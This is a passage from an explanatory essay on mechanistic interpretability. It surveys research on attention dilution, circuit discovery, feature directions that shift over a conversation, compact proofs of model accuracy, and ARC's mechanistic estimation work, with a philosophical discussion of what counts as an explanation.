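Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain attention, because the positions compete. The weight on position *k* is

weight = exp(*sₖ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

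where *sₖ* is its score and the sum covers all available positions. Suppose the right token has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the right one gets about 60 per cent of the attention. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it gets 1.5 per cent. An explanation of why the score is 5 can be perfectly correct in both texts, but the head would work only in the short one. The scores at the other positions are available to Kamath and colleagues, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter most.

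### The same connection at different positions

Automatic searches for circuits often treat a connection as the same part wherever it occurs in a text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two mistakes that result. If a connection adds 3 to the right answer's score at one position and subtracts 3 at another, its total effect is zero and the search misses it. And a connection with an effect of 0.1 at each of 50 positions will outrank one with an effect of 4 at a single position.

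Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small. When they prevented effects at different positions from cancelling out, about 17 per cent of the connections in the top 1 per cent changed, compared with 4 per cent when they used different samples of sentences. Correcting for many small effects made a similar difference. On the greater-than task, searching each position separately produced circuits that were about as faithful but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

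A search that compares sentences of different lengths needs a way to match their positions. Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, so that "war" in one example and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Language models can make these divisions almost as well as people. But every example must contain the same kinds of span in the same order, which is realistic for a set of similar sentences but not for conversations or long documents in general.

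### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee and colleagues studied a task in which Haiku has to predict when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The prediction depends on everything written since the last line break. Because Haiku receives tokens rather than letters, it must add up the tokens' lengths. It must also estimate the line width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

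Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the number of characters so far in a line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both were active around 50. Together, the features follow a single curve that twists through the residual stream, and each count is a point on that curve. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. The researchers changed Haiku's count by moving its activations from one point on the curve to another, which changed whether it predicted a line break.

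The curve also makes the next step easier to describe. A similar curve represents the line width. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A description in terms of features may also be accurate, but it would have to list many separate interactions between particular counts and widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this needless complexity a "complexity tax".

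No single head does the whole calculation. One of the heads that compare count and width gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads respond most strongly to different distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the relevant values. Several heads also share the initial counting. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. A label for one of these heads would describe a contribution that makes sense only as part of the sum.

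The account led to a prediction about unusual text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, but several that are common in code were also disruptive.

Single features were a poor unit for the final explanation, but Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they would have found the curves without these features. Their early attempts with other methods failed because they did not know which quantities to look for. They were also studying a known, measurable quantity, and it is much harder to find a simple curve for something like politeness, which has no agreed scale. Their account does not explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles documents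 in which line width changes. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends the analysis to open models and reports cases in which automatic descriptions of position features fail.

### When a direction changes its meaning

A label also assumes that a feature has the same meaning at the end of a text as at the beginning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for a direction that seemed to represent whether a statement is factual. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and trained a simple classifier to tell right from wrong answers by the model's activations. They then measured

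margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

where φ is the classifier's score. A positive margin means that right answers look more factual, and a negative one means the reverse.

In their first test, Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of false answers. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. The direction might therefore have represented which answer was expected rather than which was true. To rule this out, they trained a new classifier on questions with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that it had to identify facts in both situations.

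The new direction flipped too, but only for questions about the conversation's topic. The margin for those questions became negative during a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious and during another about chakras, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions.

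Replaying a script from another model had much the same effect as having Gemma write the conversation itself. When the script was an argument between two language models, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories that were clearly fictional had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, without a more lasting change in its knowledge.

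Lampinen and colleagues' results leave open whether the direction changed its meaning or never meant "factual". It may have represented something like "what this speaker would call true", which matches the facts in ordinary conversations. Either way, a label based on short prompts leads to wrong readings later in a conversation. In separate experiments, pushing activations along a direction sometimes had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. But they tested only a few conversations, did not establish what causes the change, and found little change in a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model.

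The change with context is not always a failure. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that English and French versions of a paragraph share a larger proportion of active features in their last sentences than in their first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite trend. The researchers conclude that the model represents the meaning of a text more fully as it reads on. Features found in isolated sentences may therefore miss part of what the model uses later in a document.

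### Adding time to the method

Standard sparse autoencoders ignore this development because they process each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies mathematically. The training objective adds up a separate penalty, *R*, for the features *zₜ* at each token. Minimising the sum is equivalent to assuming that the probability of all the features in a text is a product:

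*P*(*z*₁, …, *z_T*) ∝ exp(−λ*R*(*z*₁)) × … × exp(−λ*R*(*z_T*))

Using this objective means assuming that features at different tokens are independent and that about the same number are active at each token.

Real activations fit neither assumption. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that activations varied in more independent ways at later positions, and that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variation at a token. If an autoencoder can use only *K* features per token but the activations vary in at least *K* independent ways, it has to represent some nearly identical activations with different sets of features. A reader would then see the labels change suddenly where the model's state had barely changed. However, assuming independence does not force an autoencoder's features to be independent, so how much harm the assumption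 does is an empirical question.

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that a trained attention mechanism can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. They report that the predictable part follows the events in a story and handles sentences whose opening suggests the wrong grammar, while existing sparse autoencoders do badly at both. Researchers can still label the new part feature by feature, but the predictable part comes from the trained attention mechanism, which needs its own explanation.

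A simpler way to deal with long texts is to average the model's activations over them. If 50 features are active per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 feature activations. In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers averaged the residual stream over each message and trained an autoencoder on the averages, which would leave about 50 features to read per message. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the per-token features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

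A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better full description of a message 77 per cent of the time. Given the averaged features, it picked the right message out of ten 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features, which often reveal particular words. The improvement in quality held for messages 150 times longer than the average in training. Averaged features are useful for reviewing conversations, but they can't replace any step in the computation, because averaging discards the order of events and no layer of the model receives the average as its input.

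### Reasoning through generated text

Models that reason at length add a further complication. A language model picks each new token from its predicted probabilities and adds it to the text it reads next:

*x*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*(· | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

The model can write out the result of one pass through its layers, and that text then goes through all the layers again, so a number worked out at one token may become an input to the next calculation. Later tokens can also attend to activations from earlier ones, which can carry information that never appeared in the text.

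An attribution graph covers the choice of a single token. Explaining an answer that follows 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take 2,000 graphs and an account of how each token and the activations behind it affect the later graphs. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can also lead to different chains of reasoning. None of the experiments above explains such a computation from beginning to end. In Lampinen and colleagues' replayed conversations, text alone was enough to change how later activations should be read, which suggests one difficulty.

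Small errors in a replacement model also become more serious when it generates its own text. Suppose it picks the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time, the best agreement reported earlier for a cross-layer transcoder. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly would be 0.987¹⁰⁰, or about 27 per cent, and the chance of reproducing 1,000 would be about two in a million. After the first mismatch, the two models have different text as input, although the argument may still be the same.

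### Testing the parts together

A test of the interaction objection would replace many parts at once. For two parts, researchers could replace A and B with readable stand-ins, separately and together, and calculate

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

If the stand-ins are so poor that replacing a part has the same effect as removing it, the earlier table gives an interaction of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for addition, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for OR, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND. Since nobody can test every group, researchers would replace random groups of increasing size and have an adversary search for the worst ones. If 100 stand-ins each raise the loss by 0.002, they should raise it by 0.2 together if their effects add. A much larger increase would mean that their errors compound, or that the real parts had been compensating for them.

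To test whether an account holds over long texts, researchers would first give the original model and the partly replaced model the same document of many thousands of tokens. They would plot the difference in loss at each position, because an average over the whole document could hide a difference that grows towards the end. They would then let each model write its own reasoning from the same prompts. Because sampling is random, they would repeat this many times and compare the distributions of intermediate results and final answers as the reasoning gets longer.

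## Is there a measurable standard of full understanding?

The tests described so far produce scores, but someone still has to decide whether a given score, such as a circuit achieving 87 per cent of a model's performance, amounts to understanding. Researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a measurement in two ways. One is to measure how much an explanation helps shorten a mathematical proof about the model. The other is to test whether an explanation makes it possible to deduce the model's average performance from its weights, and how many coincidences the deduction relies on.

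### Better explanations give shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

The researchers first used ordinary methods to work out how the models do this. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4, so for the input 12, 40, 37, 5, the number 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37, and the model outputs 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which are rarely the largest of four.

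Gross and colleagues turn this explanation into a proof by writing a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a number, then proving that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular model gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy, called a bound. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the model. An explanation makes the proof shorter by reducing the number of cases to check. For example, attention only averages the things it copies, so a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the input 12, 40, 37, 5, the proof only needs to check inputs made from the largest number (40), the final number (5) and one of the others (12 or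 37). Since order hardly matters, the proof can also assume the least favourable order without loosening the bound much.

Even shorter proofs use the whole explanation, including the claim that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The table shows Gross and colleagues' results, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
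|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check simple inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the values one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation were correct. With no explanation, one would have to measure a value for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values in total.

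Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. They also gave looser bounds, because the explanation simplifies what the model does. The researchers explained each model's attention scores by approximating them with a single pattern, in which only the size of the attended number matters. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models whose scores followed this pattern more closely.

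This makes it possible to grade an explanation without asking whether anyone finds it satisfying. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge explanations from any other source, because the bound measures accuracy and the proof's length measures simplicity. The combined account of group multiplication was also tested this way. But the method has no pass mark either. Checking every input gives the tightest bound, and an empty proof that guarantees 0 per cent is the shortest. Every explanation falls between these extremes. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the models.

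### Why small errors loosen the bound

A proof has to hold no matter what the unexplained parts of a model do. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets those parts to the most damaging values possible, rather than to zero or an average.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small contributions to a score, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about 1 in either direction. A proof that can't rely on them being unrelated must allow for a total of −10. If the right answer leads by 5 points, the omitted contributions are very unlikely to change the model's answer in practice, but the proof still has to count the input as a possible mistake.

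Errors grow faster when they pass through several steps, because each step can magnify the errors from the one before. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Even parts that barely affect the output can make a bound useless. The final number in the input has a direct path to the output that bypasses the attention head, and this path contributes very little. The guaranteed accuracy was 63 per cent with one method of limiting the errors on this path and practically zero with a cruder one.

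Sometimes a little more understanding solves the problem. Suppose a proof adds two quantities that both depend on the same number, and one is lowest when that number is 3 and the other when it is 60. Adding the two minimums treats the number as if it were 3 and 60 at once. The proof can avoid this by moving most of what depends on the number into one of the two quantities before taking the minimums. The last two rows of the table differ by this change, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

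However, Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable reason why a network's errors do not build up. If so, proofs about large models may be impractical even when people understand the main mechanism well. Gross and colleagues suggest asking what typically happens instead of what could happen in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, takes this approach.

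### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC wants to deduce a model's average behaviour from its weights and structure, without generalising from sampled runs. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Unlike a bound, the estimate can be too high or too low. When two parts of a computation have no known connection, ARC treats them as independent, so small unrelated errors can cancel out.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that computes

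(*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃)

where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. In fact, they share *x*₂, and the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three inputs are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. An explanation that points out the shared input corrects the estimate.

Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Someone using sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would adjust the original estimate of 0 only for those 100 cases, because nothing in the network's known structure connects them to the remaining inputs. If there are a million possible inputs, the new estimate is 0.0001. Improving it requires finding the reason for the pattern.

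### Counting the surprises

ARC uses these estimates to define full understanding. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* introduced a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and proposed that explaining a trained model amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss. (The worked examples use accuracy, which is closely related.) A crude estimate is easy. If a model chooses between ten positions, one could guess that it is right 10 per cent of the time. To judge how good an estimate is, ARC adds up

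total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so an event with an even chance has 1 bit of surprise and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance has 10. An explanation's total surprise increases whenever it relies on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise. It also increases if the model's accuracy is still unexpected after the explanation.

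According to ARC, a model is fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected it. Suppose someone generates 1,024 random networks and keeps the best one. Choosing one network out of 1,024 is 10 bits of optimisation, so the selection accounts for 10 bits of apparent luck in its weights. If their explanation of the network's accuracy contained 30 bits of surprise, they would have to look for structure they had missed.

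### Three networks that find the second-largest number

ARC has studied one family of AlgZoo models for longest. These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and have to give the position of the second-largest. After reading each number *x*, the network updates its list of neurons *h*:

*h* ← ReLU(*Wh* + *wx*)

After reading the last number, the network multiplies *h* by another matrix to get a score for each position. A network with *d* neurons that reads *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *nd* parameters. The test inputs are random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

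**The 10-parameter network** has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs. The idea is clearest in a perfect version that ARC built by hand. After reading both numbers, its two neurons contain

ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

For 5 followed by 3, these are 0 and 2, and the second neuron's positive value tells the network that the second number is smaller. The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes, so its comparison is only nearly exact. ARC counts the surprise in explaining it as follows:

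- Rescaling the neurons so that both input weights are 1 or −1 adds nothing, because it works for any network of this kind.
- Checking the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1, answers 14 yes-or-no questions. This adds 14 bits.
- It follows that the difference between the two scores is *ax*₁ − *bx*₂, where *a* and *b* are positive and change between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is always right if the correct one of *a* and *b* is larger. Checking this adds 4 bits.
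- The other two regions contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers. There, *a* and *b* have to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048). This adds 11 bits for each region, or 22 in total.

The explanation therefore contains 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits of surprise. It predicts an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains.

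ARC considers this a full understanding because 40 bits is a plausible figure for the optimisation that selected the network. Training probably did have to make *a* and *b* nearly equal. But the amount of optimisation is judged rather than measured, so the standard is less exact than the figure of 40 bits suggests. The only firm limit on that amount is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits if each of the ten parameters took up 32.

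The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes a list of three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region separately would no longer be a satisfactory explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

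**The 432-parameter network** has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC interpreted five of its neurons:

| Neuron | What it approximately contains |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum |
| 7 | The maximum so far, minus the latest number |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number one step back |
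| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number two steps back |

(The maximum counts as 0 if all the numbers are negative.)

For example, after the list 3, 9, 7, 4, neuron 6 leaves out the 7 and neuron 1 leaves out the 9. Neurons 6 and 7 both have the value 9 − 4 = 5, but neuron 1 has the value 7 − 4 = 3. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the second-largest number then becomes the maximum. Using this idea, ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten such maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time.

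### Why the hand-built network is not an explanation

The hand-built network shows that the idea works, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't contain the same design neuron for neuron. ARC found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained network's neurons. It could interpret five of the 16 neurons, but it did not work out how the approximations in its descriptions of those five add up. The other 11 are mostly more densely connected than those five.

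The two networks also differ in accuracy. The trained one makes mistakes on 4.7 per cent of lists, almost five times as many as the hand-built one. Someone who had only the hand-built network could not deduce the trained network's 95.3 per cent accuracy or explain any of its additional mistakes. Hand-coded replacements for parts of other models raise the same question, but here the gap can be seen in a single accuracy figure.

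Readers made some progress on the problem. One found a formula that fitted the activations of four neurons well, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but said this was far from a complete explanation. Another found that removing almost any neuron severely reduced accuracy, and that the network was always right when every number except the largest two was set to zero. The network also seemed to store its answer differently depending on which of those two came first. When asked to use this to estimate accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them, the second reader offered a way to split the computation into linear steps, which is a useful simplification but not yet an estimate.

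ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand language models fully should practically have to understand the AlgZoo networks first, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This may overstate the case, since a larger model might do the same task in a tidier way. The readable design needs more neurons than the trained network has, so the trained network may be hard to read partly because it is so small.

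### Matching random sampling

Because full understanding is so hard to reach, ARC mostly works with a weaker criterion. A mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. With *N* samples, the expected squared error of sampling is

variance of the output / *N*

For the 432-parameter network, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, which gives a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. With 10,000 samples, the typical error in the estimated accuracy is √(0.045 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to get this close with no more computation than 10,000 runs of the network. It would also have to do so on average over many similar networks, since a single estimate could be right by chance. ARC suggests creating these networks by adding noise to the weights. ARC would consider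 success on this network a major breakthrough.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that every network design has an estimation method which, given a suitable explanation of any network of that design, matches sampling at any budget. The explanation must not be much longer than the network's list of weights. ARC points out that an explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the answer, so the full version of the principle gives the network a second input, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and requires accurate estimates on average over these choices. The explanation then has to help with many questions that were not known when it was written.

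An explanation does not have to give a reason for everything. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter. There may be no reason for the 49 per cent, so the method can calculate that figure by checking every combination.

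The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle doesn't do so yet, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". ARC uses the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, but admits this is not entirely correct.

Knowing a model's structure is useful in practice because it can reveal events too rare to sample. Suppose a model fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about 3 million samples and multiply them.

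### Wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC reported that it had beaten sampling on one class of networks, MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of these networks without running them on any input.

The method, called cumulant propagation, starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations in turn. The simplest version tracks averages and variances. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. More accurate versions also track how neurons vary together and how far their joint distribution departs from a bell curve. These statistics are called cumulants.

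For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a target squared error of ε², the computation grows as follows:

sampling: *n*²/ε²  cumulant propagation: *n*/ε²

The advantage therefore grows with the network's width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error, and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. But Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and their best methods beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, some matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as *N* samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 per cent.

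The method often took longer than sampling because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware, and it performs worse on deeper networks. More importantly for understanding, a random network has learned nothing, so it has no learned algorithm to explain. In a trained network, particular departures from the bell curve can become important, and the method would need an explanation that specifies which ones to track. ARC compares its result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step, updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, is still missing.

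### The estimation challenge

ARC then invited others to improve on its methods in a contest run with the company AIcrowd. Contestants write programs that use limited computation to estimate the average output of random ReLU networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any method but says ARC strongly expects the best possible ones to be mechanistic.

In Phase 1, however, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, though the organisers were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 began. The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Entries close on 17 October 2026, so the contest has no final outcome yet.

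The word "mechanistic" is vague, as one Phase 1 entry shows. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes running every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. The entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the 50 public test networks. It would pass ARC's rule of thumb because it uses no random inputs, but it learns about a network only by running it.

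Other participants combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that takes 75 per cent of its estimate from a form of covariance propagation and 25 per cent from sampling. Published descriptions may not be typical of the strongest entries. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published methods, cites one contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than their own and that nearly all of those 864 had no public description.

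Phase 1 doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which concerns the best possible methods, not the best ones found in a few months. But it shows that accuracy for a given amount of computation can't measure understanding by itself, because clever sampling can score well too. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reflect this by setting aside separate awards for the methods that most improve understanding, and by favouring mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

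### Explanations that no one can read

Even a successful mechanistic estimate may not help anyone understand the network. ARC says it is not aiming for human understanding. It expects the structure of most networks to be too complex for people to grasp in full, and it allows an explanation to be as long and incomprehensible as the network. The explanation would be read by an algorithm instead of a person. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

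Such an explanation would fail the replacement standard, but whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know how often a model will fail could use a reliable estimate without following its reasoning. She still would not know why the model fails, and she could not check the explanation herself. ARC does not require its estimation method to verify the explanation either. It hopes to rely on the process that produces explanations during training, which would have to be accurate on average.

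### A chosen quantity and a chosen set of inputs

Both compact proofs and mechanistic estimates also measure understanding of only one quantity on one distribution of inputs. The 10-parameter network is wrong once in 13,000 pairs because two numbers drawn at random from a bell curve are rarely almost equal. If every pair differed by less than one part in 2,048, the network could be wrong far more often. ARC's analysis of the weights would still be correct, and one could use it to calculate a new error rate, but the original estimate would no longer apply. In larger networks, approximations that are harmless on one set of inputs may fail on another, so the explanation itself might have to change.

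For a language model, someone also has to choose which quantity to estimate. Winer (2026) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to the model, turn this structure into advice for an estimation method, use that method to estimate something like the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce it. The estimate requires a definition of catastrophic failure precise enough to calculate with and a description of the inputs the model will receive.

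Nobody has a formula for the text that people will send to a language model, so ARC suggests using a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, and treating the two networks as one. The explanation would then have to cover both networks, and the estimate would apply to real use only to the extent that the generated inputs resemble real ones.

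## Is replacement necessary for understanding at all?

Under ARC's standard, an explanation can succeed even if nobody can read it. It also seems possible for a person to understand part of a network without being able to write a replacement for it. A mechanic can know why an engine stalls without being able to make a carburettor. If neural networks are similar, replacement may be a good test of understanding but not a requirement for it.

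### What a stand-in adds

The main argument for requiring a replacement is that it forces a vague account to become exact. To run the hypothesis "this feature marks basketball players", someone has to decide how active the feature should be on "Jordan" in a text about the country, on a retired player who now coaches, and on "the Bulls' number 23". Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, separates real explanations from sketches, which leave out crucial details or hide them behind filler terms. In interpretability, "detects", "tracks" and "processes" can be filler terms, and a program can't run until someone specifies what they mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also want explanations to be "runnable", detailed enough that one could imagine turning them into a working program.

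Replacing part of a network with an explanation of it can also show that a plausible explanation is inadequate. One-sentence descriptions of features often look convincing, but when Paulo and Belrose used such descriptions to replace a layer's output in a small model, the model did about as badly as it did with that output deleted. Even a replacement that performs well can show that an explanation is incomplete. ARC's hand-built network made far fewer mistakes than the trained one, so the explanation behind it leaves out whatever causes the trained network's extra mistakes.

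These are good reasons to attempt a replacement, but a failed attempt doesn't always show a lack of understanding. A researcher may know that a circuit averages a signal over the text without knowing the exact weights. Her replacement would then be slightly wrong, and later layers might magnify the error. But if she knew exactly what the circuit does on every input, she could in principle write it down. The claim that replacement is necessary is therefore much more convincing for complete understanding than for partial understanding.

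### Why reproducing behaviour is not enough

A lookup table shows that a successful replacement does not guarantee understanding. Suppose a researcher records an MLP's input and output at every token of a million-token test set. A table of these pairs can replace the MLP on those texts without changing the model's behaviour. A person can read any row, but the table doesn't explain how the MLP computes the output from the input.

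This table would fail on new texts, because they contain inputs it doesn't list. A complete table would pass every test of behaviour and still explain nothing, though nobody could build one. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's input at each position is a list of 768 numbers. If each number takes up 16 bits, a complete table needs 2^12,288 rows, or about 10^3,699.

The table doesn't describe a mechanism in the sense used by philosophers of science. Mechanisms became a major focus of their field around the turn of the century, and they mostly studied cases from twentieth-century biology (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mechanisms in Science*). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the resulting view that a mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the thing to be explained. In a beating heart, the parts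 include chambers, valves and muscle, and the activities include contracting, opening and closing. The organisation is the arrangement and timing that make blood flow in one direction, and a table of pressures and flows would not describe it, the parts or the activities.

Craver's main example is a model of the nerve impulse by the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. Their equations reproduce the currents through a nerve cell's membrane well enough to simulate the cell. But Hodgkin and Huxley did not know which structures in the membrane let the charged particles through. Craver argues that the equations were useful but did not explain the impulse, and that the explanation came as later researchers discovered the mechanism. He also distinguishes accounts of how a system could work from accounts of how it does work. ARC's hand-built network is an account of how a system could work.

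A complete record of a computation includes all the steps that the lookup table omits, but it doesn't give a person much understanding either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider what they call the straightforward explanation of a network's output, which lists every arithmetic step the network performed on a given input. The list describes real parts in the right order and proves that the input leads to the output. But it is as complicated as the network, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. A short description doesn't guarantee understanding, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

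A defender of the replacement standard can respond by also requiring the stand-in to be short, work on new inputs and go through the same intermediate steps as the model. These conditions would exclude both the table and the full record, but replacement would then be one requirement among several.

### What the labels contribute

Even a short stand-in may look more readable than it is. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but the same equations could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random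 strings would leave the mathematics unchanged but make the diagram much harder to read. Wentworth concludes that much of the diagram's apparent readability comes from its labels, and that connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world is the problem interpretability has to solve.

His argument also applies to hand-written code that replaces part of a network. If a researcher renames the variable "basketball_player" to "x17" or "tall_person", the program produces the same outputs and gets the same score. The score is evidence only for the program's arithmetic, so she has to test the name separately, for example by checking whether the variable is high for short basketball players and low for tall actors.

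English descriptions are different because the simulating model takes the words as input. Changing "basketball players" to "x17" would ruin the simulation, so replacing part of the network with the simulation does test the label, at least partly.

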